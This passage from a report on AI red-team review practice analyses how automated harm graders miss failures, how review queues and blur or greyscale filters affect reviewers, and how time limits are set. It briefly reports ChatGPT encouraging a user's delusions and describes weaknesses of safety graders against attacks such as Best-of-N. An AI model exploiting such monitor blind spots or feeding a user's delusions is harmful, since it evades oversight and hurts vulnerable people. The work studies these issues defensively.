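The last two studies published lower miss rates than those in the table because they divided the misses by all outputs, including harmless ones. For example, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a miss rate of 9.6%, but the grader missed about 13% of the harmful replies. The number of harmful replies in the table comes from the published precision, the share of flagged replies that were harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports the opposite problem in an English test set, which labelled many harmless items as harmful and so made graders seem to miss more than they did.

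A grader may detect one kind of harm well and not look for another. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 graders, describes Google's ShieldGemma as covering four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment. A red team that also tests for misinformation would need a second grader. A grader can also flag harmless replies because of their topic. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 harmless replies from one AI model, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons. Errors like these fill a queue with replies in which the safeguards worked.

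Graders often have little or no training in less widely used languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a grader intended for 100 languages but trained on 13, all with plenty of data. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI models gave more unsafe replies in languages with less data. If both patterns hold, graders are weakest in the languages where models give the most unsafe replies.

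Many multilingual tests are translated from English, and Zhao and colleagues argue that translation loses local expressions and cultural meanings. They instead wrote test items based on local regulations in 13 language settings, and disguised some items as routine official enquiries. Five language models labelled each item, and the researchers dropped any item on which fewer than four models agreed. This filter probably removed some of the hardest cases, so graders may do worse in practice than on this test. Human annotators agreed with the labels on the remaining items only 81.6% of the time.

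Most of these measurements are for text. That includes the 98% in the table, because models that accept audio usually reply in writing. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a grader would judge a scream or a threatening voice. For images, Bao and colleagues' examples suggest that graders have the most trouble with small details and implied meanings.

**Unfamiliar outputs.** Red teams push AI models into unusual behaviour, so the outputs may look unlike anything in a grader's training data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders on outputs from four AI models under five kinds of attack, using 6,642 human labels. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless outputs, many of the graders did little better than guessing. For one AI model, the chance that a grader called JailJudge scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on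 the attack. At 50%, no threshold usefully separates harmful outputs from harmless ones.

Those outputs were unusually hard to grade, however. People labelled only the ones that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged, so every harmless output in the set was one it had wrongly flagged. Even so, people rated the largest group of outputs as explicit refusals. Graders would probably do better on an ordinary mix. The researchers limited labelling to flagged outputs because most attacks fail and one method made up to 10,000 attempts per request. This was in effect a flag-only queue, so they couldn't tell how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT had missed.

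*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that graders also did worse on prompts written for the test than on public ones, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

Adding a second grader has limited benefit because graders tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time on outputs that all the other graders got wrong. On some types of request, nearly all the graders gave the same wrong answer.

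The remaining option is to have people label a sample and compare their labels with the classifier's. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about hiring workers on Mechanical Turk to check whether a classifier's verdicts were "good enough to believe or not". Others used students or colleagues, and there were no agreed standards for choosing labelers. The choice matters because people have blind spots too. Wan and colleagues note that someone who can tell whether code would run may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

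### When one grader does two jobs

Many AI products have an output filter, a grader that blocks harmful replies before users see them. If a red team tests the product with its filter on and uses the same grader to choose what reviewers see, the screening can't find the filter's mistakes.

Of the 200 severe failures, the filter blocks 190 and misses 10 because they score below its threshold. The screening software gives those 10 the same low scores and passes them as safe, so reviewers never see them and the team reports that no severe failure got past the filter. The software's sensitivity is 95% across all 200 failures but zero for the 10 that would reach users.

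Of the ten outputs the filter missed, a different grader would find nine or ten if it had 95% sensitivity and its errors were unrelated to the filter's. If it shared most of the filter's weaknesses and caught only 30%, it would find three. Using the same grader with a lower threshold would catch outputs that scored just below the original threshold, but not those that scored close to zero. The team could also turn off the filter's blocking during testing and record which outputs it would have blocked. This separates the model's failures from the filter's, but people would still have to look for the filter's misses without its help.

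An automated attacker can also use the grader's score to pick its best results, and over thousands of attempts the false alarms add up. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind called Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the grader, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs were harmful, although it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs. People reviewing those flagged outputs would spend most of their time on false alarms.

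### Why rare failures are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of the items they are looking for when those items are rare. Participants looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage at an airport. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

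In follow-up experiments two years later, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people could still tell targets from other objects but had become more willing to say that nothing was there. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again.

Expertise doesn't prevent the effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added test mammograms to the normal workload of a breast cancer clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock similarly found that people were worse at catching malicious emails when there were fewer of them.

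Rarity may affect judgments of borderline cases differently. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues found that people began to call neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became less common. They found the same effect with unethical research proposals. A reviewer who rarely sees real harm might therefore overlook a dangerous step in a long transcript but rate a mildly rude reply too severely.

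Nobody seems to have tested either effect on red-team reviewers. The low-prevalence effect probably matters most where reviewers have to search, as in long conversations, crowded images and video. It should matter much less for a gory picture that fills the screen.

Where the effect does apply, a flag-only queue can help by raising the prevalence of severe failures. In the example, they make up 0.2% of all outputs but 3.7% of the queue. Suppose reviewers miss them at the rates in the 2005 experiment, which would be 22% at 3.7% prevalence (an estimate between the measured points). They would find 148 of the 190 severe failures in the queue, compared with 140 of all 200 if they read all 100,000 outputs and missed 30%. With the queue, reviewers would find slightly more severe failures for about a twentieth of the reading, even though it leaves out 10 of them.

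Lowering the threshold has limited benefit for the same reason. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the grader hides only four severe failures, but severe failures make up a smaller share of the queue and reviewers find about 145 of them. At 20%, reviewers find about 139. These differences are small and the miss rates come from a different task, so the example can't show which threshold is best. It does suggest that sending reviewers more items may not help them find more failures.

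Automatic labelling can lower prevalence by removing the clearest violations from the queue. If software labelled 150 of the 190 severe failures and 50 other items, 40 severe failures would remain among 4,980 items, or 0.8%. At a miss rate of 30%, reviewers would overlook 12 of the 40, compared with nine at the earlier rate. They could miss more than that, because these 40 are also the less obvious failures. Seeded items would raise prevalence again, but they would also restore some of the exposure that the labelling removed.

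### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

Screening doesn't protect anyone if nobody reads the flagged items. The clearest examples come from public use of ChatGPT rather than red-teaming. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to go through millions of messages and couldn't keep up with the disturbing ones.

OpenAI reports that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). If a reviewer spent two minutes on each person's conversation and four hours a day on this material, OpenAI would need about 2,250 reviewers for this harm alone, even with a grader that raised no false alarms.

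A queue also contains only what someone has decided to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or distress. Suitable software can also exist without anyone acting on its results. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the conversations of a man whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him, although it isn't clear that the company was running them on his chats at the time.

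More reviewers would not have solved every problem. In one case, OpenAI's automated review flagged the conversations of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Canada, and employees urged the company's leaders to warn the police. The leaders decided against it, according to Christian in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*.

A red team has more control over its review load than a company with hundreds of millions of users, because it chooses how many outputs to generate. It can still end up with more flagged items than its reviewers have time to read, especially if it also limits their hours, so the order of review matters. Suppose reviewers can read only 2,000 of the 5,180 flagged items. If they start with the highest scores, they will see about 177 of the 190 severe failures, under the same bell-curve assumptions as before.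 If they read items in the order they arrived, they will see about 73. But starting with the highest scores also exposes reviewers to the highest concentration of harmful material, and the failures they never reach will be the ones least obvious to the grader.

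## Blurred, greyscale and partly hidden images

Even when a harmful output reaches a reviewer, a display filter can change how it looks or sounds. In the five-stage model, this affects recognition and grading. People who see less detail should be less upset and miss more. The evidence that they miss more is better than the evidence that they are less upset.

### How the filters work

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A neighbour at distance r gets a weight proportional to

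e^(−r²/2σ²)

so nearby pixels count for more than distant ones. The strength of the blur, σ (sigma), is a distance in pixels. About 86% of the weight comes from pixels within 2σ, which means 14 pixels when σ is 7 and 28 when σ is 14.

Blur removes fine detail first. Stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep about 55% of their contrast at σ = 7 but only 9% at σ = 14. Because σ is measured in pixels, the same value hides much more of a small image than of a large one.

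Greyscale keeps the brightness of each pixel and discards its colour. Outlines stay sharp, but different things can look alike. Under one common formula, a blood red (200, 20 and 20 on the usual 0–255 scale for red, green and blue) and a muddy brown (90, 70 and 50) become the same shade of grey.

Filters can be fixed, or they can have reveal controls that let the reviewer weaken or remove them. A slider weakens the blur across the whole image, a click permanently uncovers a small region, and hovering uncovers a region only while the pointer is over it.

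Moderation companies already use some of these tools. According to Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Facebook gave its moderators settings in 2019 to blur images and video and to mute sound. Microsoft released a video tool with adjustable blur and a black-and-white mode the same year, but Das and colleagues found no evaluation of it. Reviewers can also shrink an image or video, or have software redraw it as a sketch or cartoon. Text is harder to soften because most of its effect comes from its meaning.

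### What fixed blur costs and reveal controls recover

Das and colleagues compared six ways of displaying images, using a different group of Mechanical Turk workers for each. Every worker labelled nine images from the web as sexual, graphic, safe or other. Three were sexual, three were violent or gory, and three were safe, and the set included both cartoons and realistic images. The published percentages are consistent with groups of roughly 30 to 40 people.

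| Display | Change in labelling accuracy | Agreed "I would feel emotionally drained from this work" |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed blur, σ = 7 | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Fixed blur, σ = 14 | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Click | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Hover | +0.4 points | 18% |

All three reveal controls started at a blur of σ = 14, and they recovered most or all of the accuracy that people lost when they couldn't lift that blur. Accuracy with each control didn't differ significantly from accuracy with the unblurred display, but a modest loss is still possible. If people normally label nine images in ten correctly, chance alone can shift the gap between two groups of this size by about five percentage points in either direction, so the slider's 4.5-point drop could be real.

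Das and colleagues recommend the hover design, whose users had significantly lower average exhaustion scores than people who saw unblurred images. Clicking also uncovers an image piece by piece, but more people expected to feel drained by it than by seeing everything. Das and colleagues suspect that the clicking itself was tiring. If so, the exhaustion questions partly measured tedium, and a low score is weaker evidence that hovering protects people from the content.

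The workers were also imagining a job they didn't have, after a task that took about 14 minutes. Their negative mood hardly differed between displays, although those with the slider reported more positive mood than those without a filter. Das and colleagues published the number of clicks and mouse movements but not how much of each image people uncovered, so it is unclear how much less the hover group saw.

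### Greyscale and blur in Google's review queues

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested two filters with professional reviewers doing real work at Google. The reviewers worked for two weeks with the normal display and then two weeks with a filter. Seventy-six used greyscale and could switch back to colour. Another 37 used blur, scaled to the height of each image, and could see the original by hovering over it.

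Positive mood rose under greyscale and fell under blur, while negative mood didn't change under either. Reviewers thought greyscale softened the images but found the blur frustrating. Das and colleagues report that reviewers using greyscale still flagged the most violent and extreme images effectively. They also describe the accuracy losses in their experiment as consistent with the Google results, although Google's reviewers could lift the blur and the Mechanical Turk workers with fixed blur couldn't.

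The same people worked under both conditions, so differences between groups can't explain the changes in mood. But something else could have changed between the first fortnight and the second. The later images may have been milder, for example, which could account for the better mood under greyscale. Any effect on accuracy would also depend on how often reviewers turned the filter off. A reviewer who turns it off for every doubtful image should be about as accurate as before, but will also see most of what the filter was supposed to hide.

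### Filters that did not reduce distress

In 2026, psychologists at Flinders University in Australia published the strongest test of the emotional benefit. They recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, few of whom had moderated content before. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 309 people to see 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Participants decided whether each image broke Facebook's rules and, if so, which rule.

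Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever they involuntarily remembered one of the images. Intrusive memories like these are a common symptom of PTSD.

Neither filter made a detectable difference. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by similar amounts in all three groups. People who saw blurred images had 1.42 times as many intrusive memories as those who saw the originals, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 2.12. That interval is consistent with no effect or a doubling, but not with a reduction of more than about 6%. The ratio for greyscale was 1.13, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.69, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

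Participants may have imagined what the filters hid. On a four-point scale, people in the blur group rated their effort to imagine the missing details at 3.76 on average, close to the maximum of "a lot". The greyscale group rated their effort to imagine the missing colours at 2.80. Because the two questions differed and the unfiltered group answered neither, these ratings don't show that imagination cancelled out the benefit of the filters.

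In the second experiment, 365 people chose how to view the images. Most (70%) chose the originals, while 16% chose greyscale and 14% chose blur. About half of those who chose the originals said they wanted to make accurate decisions. Others said they wanted to see the images in their true form (13%), felt able to tolerate graphic material (12%), or were curious or preferred a clear view (10%). A few said they didn't want to leave the images to their imagination.

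People who chose a filter had similar changes in mood and anxiety to those who didn't, and about as many intrusive memories, but they rated those memories as more distressing. People who are easily upset are probably more likely to choose a filter, so this difference doesn't show that filters make memories worse. The similar outcomes could also hide a benefit, since the people who chose filters might have felt worse without them. The first experiment avoids this problem and also found no benefit.

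Even so, about 68% of participants who chose greyscale and 51% of those who chose blur said the filter had made the images less impactful. If a developer evaluates a filter by asking reviewers whether it helps, the reviewers could therefore say yes even if their distress hasn't changed.

### Why the experiments disagree

The three sets of results only partly conflict. None showed that blur or greyscale reduced negative mood. The benefits in the two earlier experiments were in positive mood and expected exhaustion, but the Flinders researchers also measured positive mood and found no benefit from either filter.

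Part of the difference between the Google and Flinders results may arise because Google compared reviewers with themselves. Its reviewers had just spent two weeks without the filter, so they knew what had changed and could probably guess why. People who expect a tool to protect them may report feeling better, and the contrast with the previous two weeks may strengthen that impression. In the first Flinders experiment, each person saw only one kind of display and had no reason to expect it to help. The researchers also excluded a participant who guessed the main hypothesis.

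Expectation can't explain everything, because the people who chose a filter in the second Flinders experiment expected it to help. They chose once for the whole task, whereas the workers with a slider could adjust each image. That control might improve someone's mood even if the blur itself does nothing. Das and colleagues quote Chris Harrison, a psychologist on Facebook's resiliency team, who argued that moderators benefit from more control over what they see and how.

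The Google results complicate that explanation, since reviewers there could lift the blur by hovering and still ended up in a worse mood. The amount of hovering may matter, because doing it for nine images is a minor inconvenience, but doing it all day for two weeks could be very frustrating, particularly for someone with a quota. Greyscale avoids this problem because it usually leaves the image readable.

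The first Flinders experiment is the best evidence on fixed filters because it randomly assigned participants to groups of about 100. It suggests that a developer shouldn't count on fixed filters to reduce immediate distress. It provides little evidence about adjustable filters or about people who have done the work for months.

### What the accuracy figures can bear

The Flinders researchers also checked whether filters changed people's decisions. Out of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, participants in the first experiment flagged an average of 13.56 without a filter, 13.45 with blur and 13.43 with greyscale. Scores in the second experiment were similar. These results don't establish that the filters are harmless to accuracy, because the experiments were not designed to test this and the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory.

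Scores this close to 14 left little room to detect a difference between displays. The researchers had also run a pilot test, and when people couldn't identify a blurred image, they replaced it or changed the level of blur. That made sense for a study of distress, since participants had to know what they were looking at, but it removed the images on which a filter would reduce accuracy most.

They also excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 images wrong, which removed 15 people from the first experiment. If the blur caused some of those errors, the exclusion made blurring look less harmful to accuracy than it was. In the most extreme case, where all 15 came from the blur group, that group's miss rate would have been at least 7% rather than the published 4%. The rate for people who saw the originals was 3%. There is no reason to think the exclusions were that uneven, but the published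 averages aren't enough to rule it out.

The figures from Das and colleagues have a different weakness, which is that they measure how often people chose the right label overall, not how often they missed the worst images. A worker who labelled a gory image as sexual made an error but still noticed something was wrong. But if the safe images were unaffected, the entire loss of accuracy fell on the six harmful images in each set of nine, and accuracy on those six would have dropped by about 17 points at σ = 7 and 40 points at σ = 14. If the loss fell only on the three graphic images, the drops would have been about 35 and 81 points.

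The 11.5-point loss at σ = 7 matches the drop in recognition from 0.95 to 0.835 in the earlier worked example. It is a reasonable starting point for a fixed blur, but the true drop for severe failures could be much smaller or much larger. Das and colleagues also removed ambiguous and low-quality images, so their workers had easier decisions than most professional reviewers do.

The Google experiment is more realistic because it took place in real queues. Reviewers still flagged the most extreme images in greyscale, which is encouraging, but those images may also be the easiest to recognise without colour. A red team most needs to know what share of severe failures reviewers catch with and without a filter. Neither the labelling accuracy that Das and colleagues measured nor the Flinders scores show this.

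### Sketches, paintings and cartoons

Blur hides important and unimportant details alike. Software that redraws an image might keep the outlines a reviewer needs while making the scene look less real. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery Using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 107 people, mostly journalists, human rights investigators and others whose work can involve disturbing images.

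Participants described one filtered image for each of five filters. They also rated seven negative feelings, such as distress and fear, for both the filtered and original versions. Finally, they saw four more images, each in all five styles, and rated how disturbing each version was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Filter | Could describe the image | Reduction in negative feelings | How disturbing the four shared images were |
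|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white drawing | 97% | 30% | 1.98 |
| Partial blur, over the disturbing area | 96% | 26% | 3.37 |
| Coloured drawing | 82% | 18% | 2.44 |
| Painting | 81% | 38% | 2.69 |
| Full blur | 7% | 26% | 3.00 |

The black-and-white drawing did best overall. But the filters are less comparable than the first two columns of results suggest, because each was applied to a different image. The coloured drawing was made from the least upsetting picture, so there was less distress to remove. Another image might have remained recognisable under the same full blur. The ratings in the last column are a fairer comparison because every filter was applied to the same four images, and the black-and-white drawing also did best there.

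Participants saw both the filtered and original images, so they could easily guess that the filters were supposed to help. The measured drop in distress may therefore be larger than the real one. Some people found that the painting filter made things worse. One said an image of an injured person was so unclear that the uncertainty itself was disturbing.

Participants were more willing to use partial blur at work than any other filter, giving it an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the drawing. They liked seeing the rest of the scene. But they identified the image mainly from the clear parts, and the hidden area often determines the image's severity. A reviewer could correctly describe a street with a person lying on the ground without knowing whether that person was asleep, injured or dead.

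In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked viewers of filtered video more detailed questions. Each group of 40 Mechanical Turk workers watched ten car-crash clips and answered 30 questions about the weather, the location and the number of cars involved. The clips lasted 10 to 15 seconds and showed no injuries.

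| Display | Correct answers, of 30 | Negative emotions that rose significantly, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original video | 22.4 | 6 |
| Greyscale | 21.1 | 6 |
| Blur | 18.0 | 5 |
| Cartoon | 13.2 | 0 |

Of the three filters, only the cartoon filter seemed to prevent negative emotions from rising, but people who used it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Blur reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points and did little to limit negative emotions. The difference between greyscale and the original images was small enough to be due to chance.

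Counting significant changes within each group is a crude way to compare filters, because an emotion can rise by almost the same amount in two groups but reach significance in only one. Comparing the changes directly would give stronger evidence that cartoons protect people. The loss of accuracy is clearer, although the questions tested how well people noticed details of a crash, not whether they could recognise a severe failure.

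In one study of redrawing, 97% of people understood the black-and-white drawing, while in the other, the cartoon group got most questions wrong. The studies used different tasks as well as different filters and materials, so these results don't necessarily conflict. Someone can understand that a picture shows a dead man without being able to answer questions about the details. Recognising an output as harmful may require only the general scene, but grading its severity often depends on details that a drawing leaves out or changes.

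### Can a filter protect someone who understands the image?

If an image is upsetting because of what it shows, a filter may protect people only by preventing them from understanding it. In *Subjective Affective Responses to Natural Scenes Require Understanding, Not Spatial Frequency Bands*, Mastria, Codispoti and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea with 15 volunteers. They filtered photographs so that each kept only a narrow band of detail, somewhere between coarse shapes and fine edges. The volunteers saw each photograph for 0.8 seconds, rated their feelings and described the scene.

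When people correctly described a degraded picture, unpleasant scenes affected them more than neutral ones, and the effect was similar across most levels of detail. When they misunderstood a heavily degraded picture, their ratings of unpleasant and neutral scenes did not differ significantly. Blurring may therefore do little to protect a reviewer who works out what an image shows. A reviewer who can't work it out is spared the distress but may miss the model's failure.

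The degraded images of attacks and injuries were also harder to identify than those of everyday life. At the coarsest level of detail, people correctly described unpleasant scenes in 12 of 90 viewings and neutral scenes in 52 of 90. At the next level, the figures were 54 and 84. Mastria and colleagues suggest that injured people are harder to recognise because they may be in unusual positions or missing body parts.

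This is the closest evidence that removing detail affects severe images most, but it comes from a small group and brief viewings. The filter also removed different information than an ordinary blur would. The scoring may have been stricter for unpleasant scenes, because people had to distinguish attacks from injuries, while all the neutral scenes belonged to one category. Even at the most favourable level of detail, people correctly described only 72 of 90 unpleasant scenes, compared with 89 of 90 neutral ones.

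Making pictures smaller may partly protect viewers without hiding everything. In *Effects of Picture Size Reduction and Blurring on Emotional Engagement*, De Cesarei and Codispoti (2010) showed 40 people intact, blurred and reduced versions of emotional and neutral pictures. They had people rate their arousal on a nine-point scale and measured their skin conductance, which rises when a strong reaction to a picture makes them sweat.

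For pictures of mutilated bodies, average arousal was 6.23 at full size, 5.82 with the stronger blur and 4.93 when the picture was shrunk to an eighth of its original width. Shrinking also reduced the effect of emotional pictures on skin conductance more than blurring did. But people blinked harder at a sudden noise while viewing scenes of threat or mutilation at every size and level of blur, so the pictures still triggered a defensive response.

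A small image is easy to produce and enlarge, so it is a plausible first view for reviewers. However, De Cesarei and Codispoti did not test how accurately people judged the pictures, and viewers found the smaller versions less detailed than the blurred ones. They also used only still images, so we can't tell from their study how well a smaller display works for video. None of the filter experiments described here measured the effect of muting sound.

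### Details that decide how severe an image is

None of these experiments tested reviewers on outputs that an AI model produced during red-teaming. Das and colleagues used images from the web, Google's reviewers worked through live queues, and Lee and colleagues used crash videos. Sarridis and colleagues used AI to filter disturbing images, not to create them. In *Position*, a 2026 paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues still treat minimising human exposure as an open problem.

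Some of the findings probably carry over, since blurring removes the same information from a generated image as from a photograph, but red teams often have to make different decisions. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a red team whose trained annotators scored videos from 1 to 5 in several categories of harm and marked the frames where unsafe content began and ended. The team tested and annotated more than 10,000 prompt-video pairs. With blurred videos, annotators might still easily recognize a crash or a fight but struggle to choose between a 3 and a 5, or to find the frame where an injury first appears.

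Each detail below could change the severity of an image without changing its broad category. The last column is an inference from how the filters work, since nobody seems to have measured these losses in red-team outputs.

| Detail | How it can change severity | Filters likely to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent age | A sexual image may show a child instead of an adult | Blur, small size, redrawing |
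| Injury | A struggle may turn out to be torture or a killing | Blur, or greyscale when colour is the main clue |
| Identity | A fabricated sexual image may show a real person | Blur, small size, redrawing |
| Symbols and small text | A badge or caption may turn an ordinary scene into propaganda | Blur, small size |
| Realism | A convincing fake may deceive people when an obvious drawing would not | Blur, redrawing |

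At σ = 14, most of each pixel's new value comes from a circle 56 pixels across, so a face 60 pixels wide would become little more than a patch of skin colour. A reviewer could still label the image "sexual" and be scored as fully correct in an experiment like the one by Das and colleagues, but couldn't judge the person's age or identity.

Image models sometimes produce malformed hands or extra limbs, and a reviewer who sees only a blurred version may not be able to tell whether a dark patch is a wound or a rendering error. Redrawing also makes a photorealistic image and a cartoon look more alike, so reviewers can't judge how convincing the original is.

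Testers usually know the prompt, which gives them an advantage over moderators. Someone who asked for a stabbing may recognise one in an image too blurred for other people to make out. But knowing the prompt can also lead testers to see a knife only because they expected one, or to overlook a more serious failure that they hadn't asked for.

### Using filters without relying on them

Reveal controls are safer than fixed filters, but they work only when the reviewer uses them. If a blurred image looks mildly sexual and the person in it seems to be an adult, a reviewer has little reason to uncover the face. A machine-written description that makes an image sound harmless creates the same problem.

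A team could reduce this risk by using filters to sort outputs but not to assign final severity ratings. Reviewers might start with a small greyscale version, which should be enough to set aside many obviously harmless images. Before rating any sexual or violent image, they would have to uncover the details that could put it in a worse class, such as faces, wounds and writing. This would limit unnecessary exposure, but reviewers would still have to see the images that matter most. Many of the professionals surveyed by Sarridis and colleagues similarly said they would eventually have to inspect the original.

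Several of them suggested using a filtered version to prepare for the original, but that may not make the original easier to see. PsyPost's *Instagram's content warning screens may increase anxiety, study finds* describes experiments on Instagram's warning screens, which cover a sensitive image with a blur. The screens raised negative emotions even when people never saw the images behind them, and they did not significantly change people's reactions to the negative images they did see.

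Advice on how to cope may be more useful than blurring images. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* describes experiments in which researchers trained people to distract themselves or think about an image differently, then added reminders to the warning screens. The reminders reduced distress. These experiments involved social media content, not professional review, but a red team could use the same approach without hiding anything from its reviewers.

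Reviewers also need enough time to uncover what they are supposed to check. A reviewer with an hourly quota may guess from the blurred version, even if the rules require a closer look. Recording which parts of an image each reviewer uncovered would help a team tell careful judgements from guesses and see how much exposure the filter prevented.

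## Time limits and rotation

Time limits and rotation reduce how many disturbing images one person sees without altering the images. Managers can cap hours, schedule breaks, move people between harm categories or to other work, and give them time to recover after a bad session. In the five-stage model, these limits can improve or worsen elicitation, recognition and grading. Limiting hours may help a reviewer catch failures they would miss when tired, but a tester who changes topic every few days may never get good at any of them.

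### The published rules

The clearest rules come from organisations that moderate content or grade child sexual abuse images. Huddleston (2018) reported a cap that YouTube's chief executive announced that year. Google, which owns YouTube, has since published standards for the companies that supply its moderators. The table also draws on IWF's *How we protect our people*, Sussex Police's *Viewing Digital Material of an Indecent Nature Policy* (2026), *Best Practices for Mental Wellness in Content Moderation* from the moderation company WebPurify, and the handbook of a Danish hotline run by Save the Children.

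| Organisation | Limit on disturbing material | Breaks and scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, according to Huddleston | Four hours a day | – |
| Google | Five hours a day | Paid wellness breaks, with extra break time for voluntary overtime |
| IWF | Five hours a day | Hourly breaks, a 4pm finish and no overtime |
| Sussex Police | Half of a shift (recommended) | – |
| WebPurify | – | A break every two hours |
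| Save the Children | – | Hotline work early in the day, not several weeks in a row and not straight after a holiday |

Rules for recovering after a bad session are vaguer. Google's suppliers should let moderators take breaks whenever they need them, and IWF also allows this, "no questions asked". Sussex Police expect line managers to talk to officers after a viewing and to watch for distress that may appear weeks or months later. None of these rules sets a minimum time away.

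No AI developer seems to have published a daily time limit for its own testers. Anthropic only encouraged its 2022 testers to limit their hours. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises organisers to decide whether to move testers to different harms in each round, for fresh perspectives and creativity rather than to protect them. Developers may have stricter rules that they keep private. Gillespie and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to disclose how their red teams work.

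A published cap doesn't guarantee shorter hours. Tubefilter (2020) summarises allegations that Accenture, a contractor that supplied moderators to YouTube, promised one or two hours of graphic material a week in its hiring materials, but that moderators in Austin, Texas, had to review for at least five hours a day and work through breaks. Software can make a cap harder to ignore. According to Magnet Forensics' *Officer wellness*, the company's tool for police examiners can tell them to stop grading for the day. A cap that cuts wages also gives people a reason to evade it. Google requires suppliers to pay moderators for the full shift.

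Google, IWF and Sussex Police give no evidence for the specific limits they chose. Britain's national training for officers who grade images has dropped its rigid time limits, although it still recommends the half-shift maximum. The surveys of moderators don't identify a safe number of hours. Evidence from police work is also limited. The College of Policing describes a Nottinghamshire team that uses screen breaks, "welfare walks" and mandatory counselling, but the team's overall impact has been difficult to measure. *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (2023) found that many investigators use strategies that correlate with better well-being, but the correlation could also arise because people who feel better find those strategies easier to keep up.

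Forensic Focus' *Protecting The Protectors* describes shorter sessions and scheduled breaks as evidence-based. There is good evidence that breaks can help people stay alert, but it doesn't show that a five-hour cap is better than a four-hour one.

### How long people can keep looking

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, ran the classic experiment on attention to find out why radar operators missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and reported the occasional step that was twice as long. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and 27% to 28% after that. The miss rate did not rise this way for people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

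If a reviewer's recognition of severe failures fell by the same amount as detection in Mackworth's study, from 84% to 74%, the team would catch about an eighth fewer of them after the first half-hour. But Mackworth's task was extremely dull, and his participants could not slow down or look again, whereas reviewers usually control their own pace. Testers also have to keep thinking of replies, which makes their work more tiring in some ways but less monotonous.

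A much larger study of professionals, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (2016), found no such decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied the screening of about 1.2 million women in England, in which two readers examined each batch of mammograms. In half of the batches, the second reader worked through the cases in the opposite order, so that the two wouldn't both be tired when they reached the same case. This made almost no difference to the cancer detection rate (0.88% compared with 0.87%), and detection did not fall as readers worked through a batch.

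The result suggests that a team shouldn't assume its reviewers deteriorate as quickly as Mackworth's participants. But the batches averaged only about 32 women, so it doesn't show that people can review all day without missing more. Neither study used disturbing material, which might hold people's attention for longer or lead them to look away sooner. Nobody seems to have measured how a red-team reviewer's sensitivity changes over a shift.

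Pendse and colleagues cite a warning that journalists with unhealed trauma can feel less mentally agile and get stuck on a few aspects of a story. A tester in that state might keep rewording one failed attack instead of trying a new approach. A manager who counted only hours or prompts wouldn't notice, because the log would still contain plenty of attempts.

### Habituation and turnover

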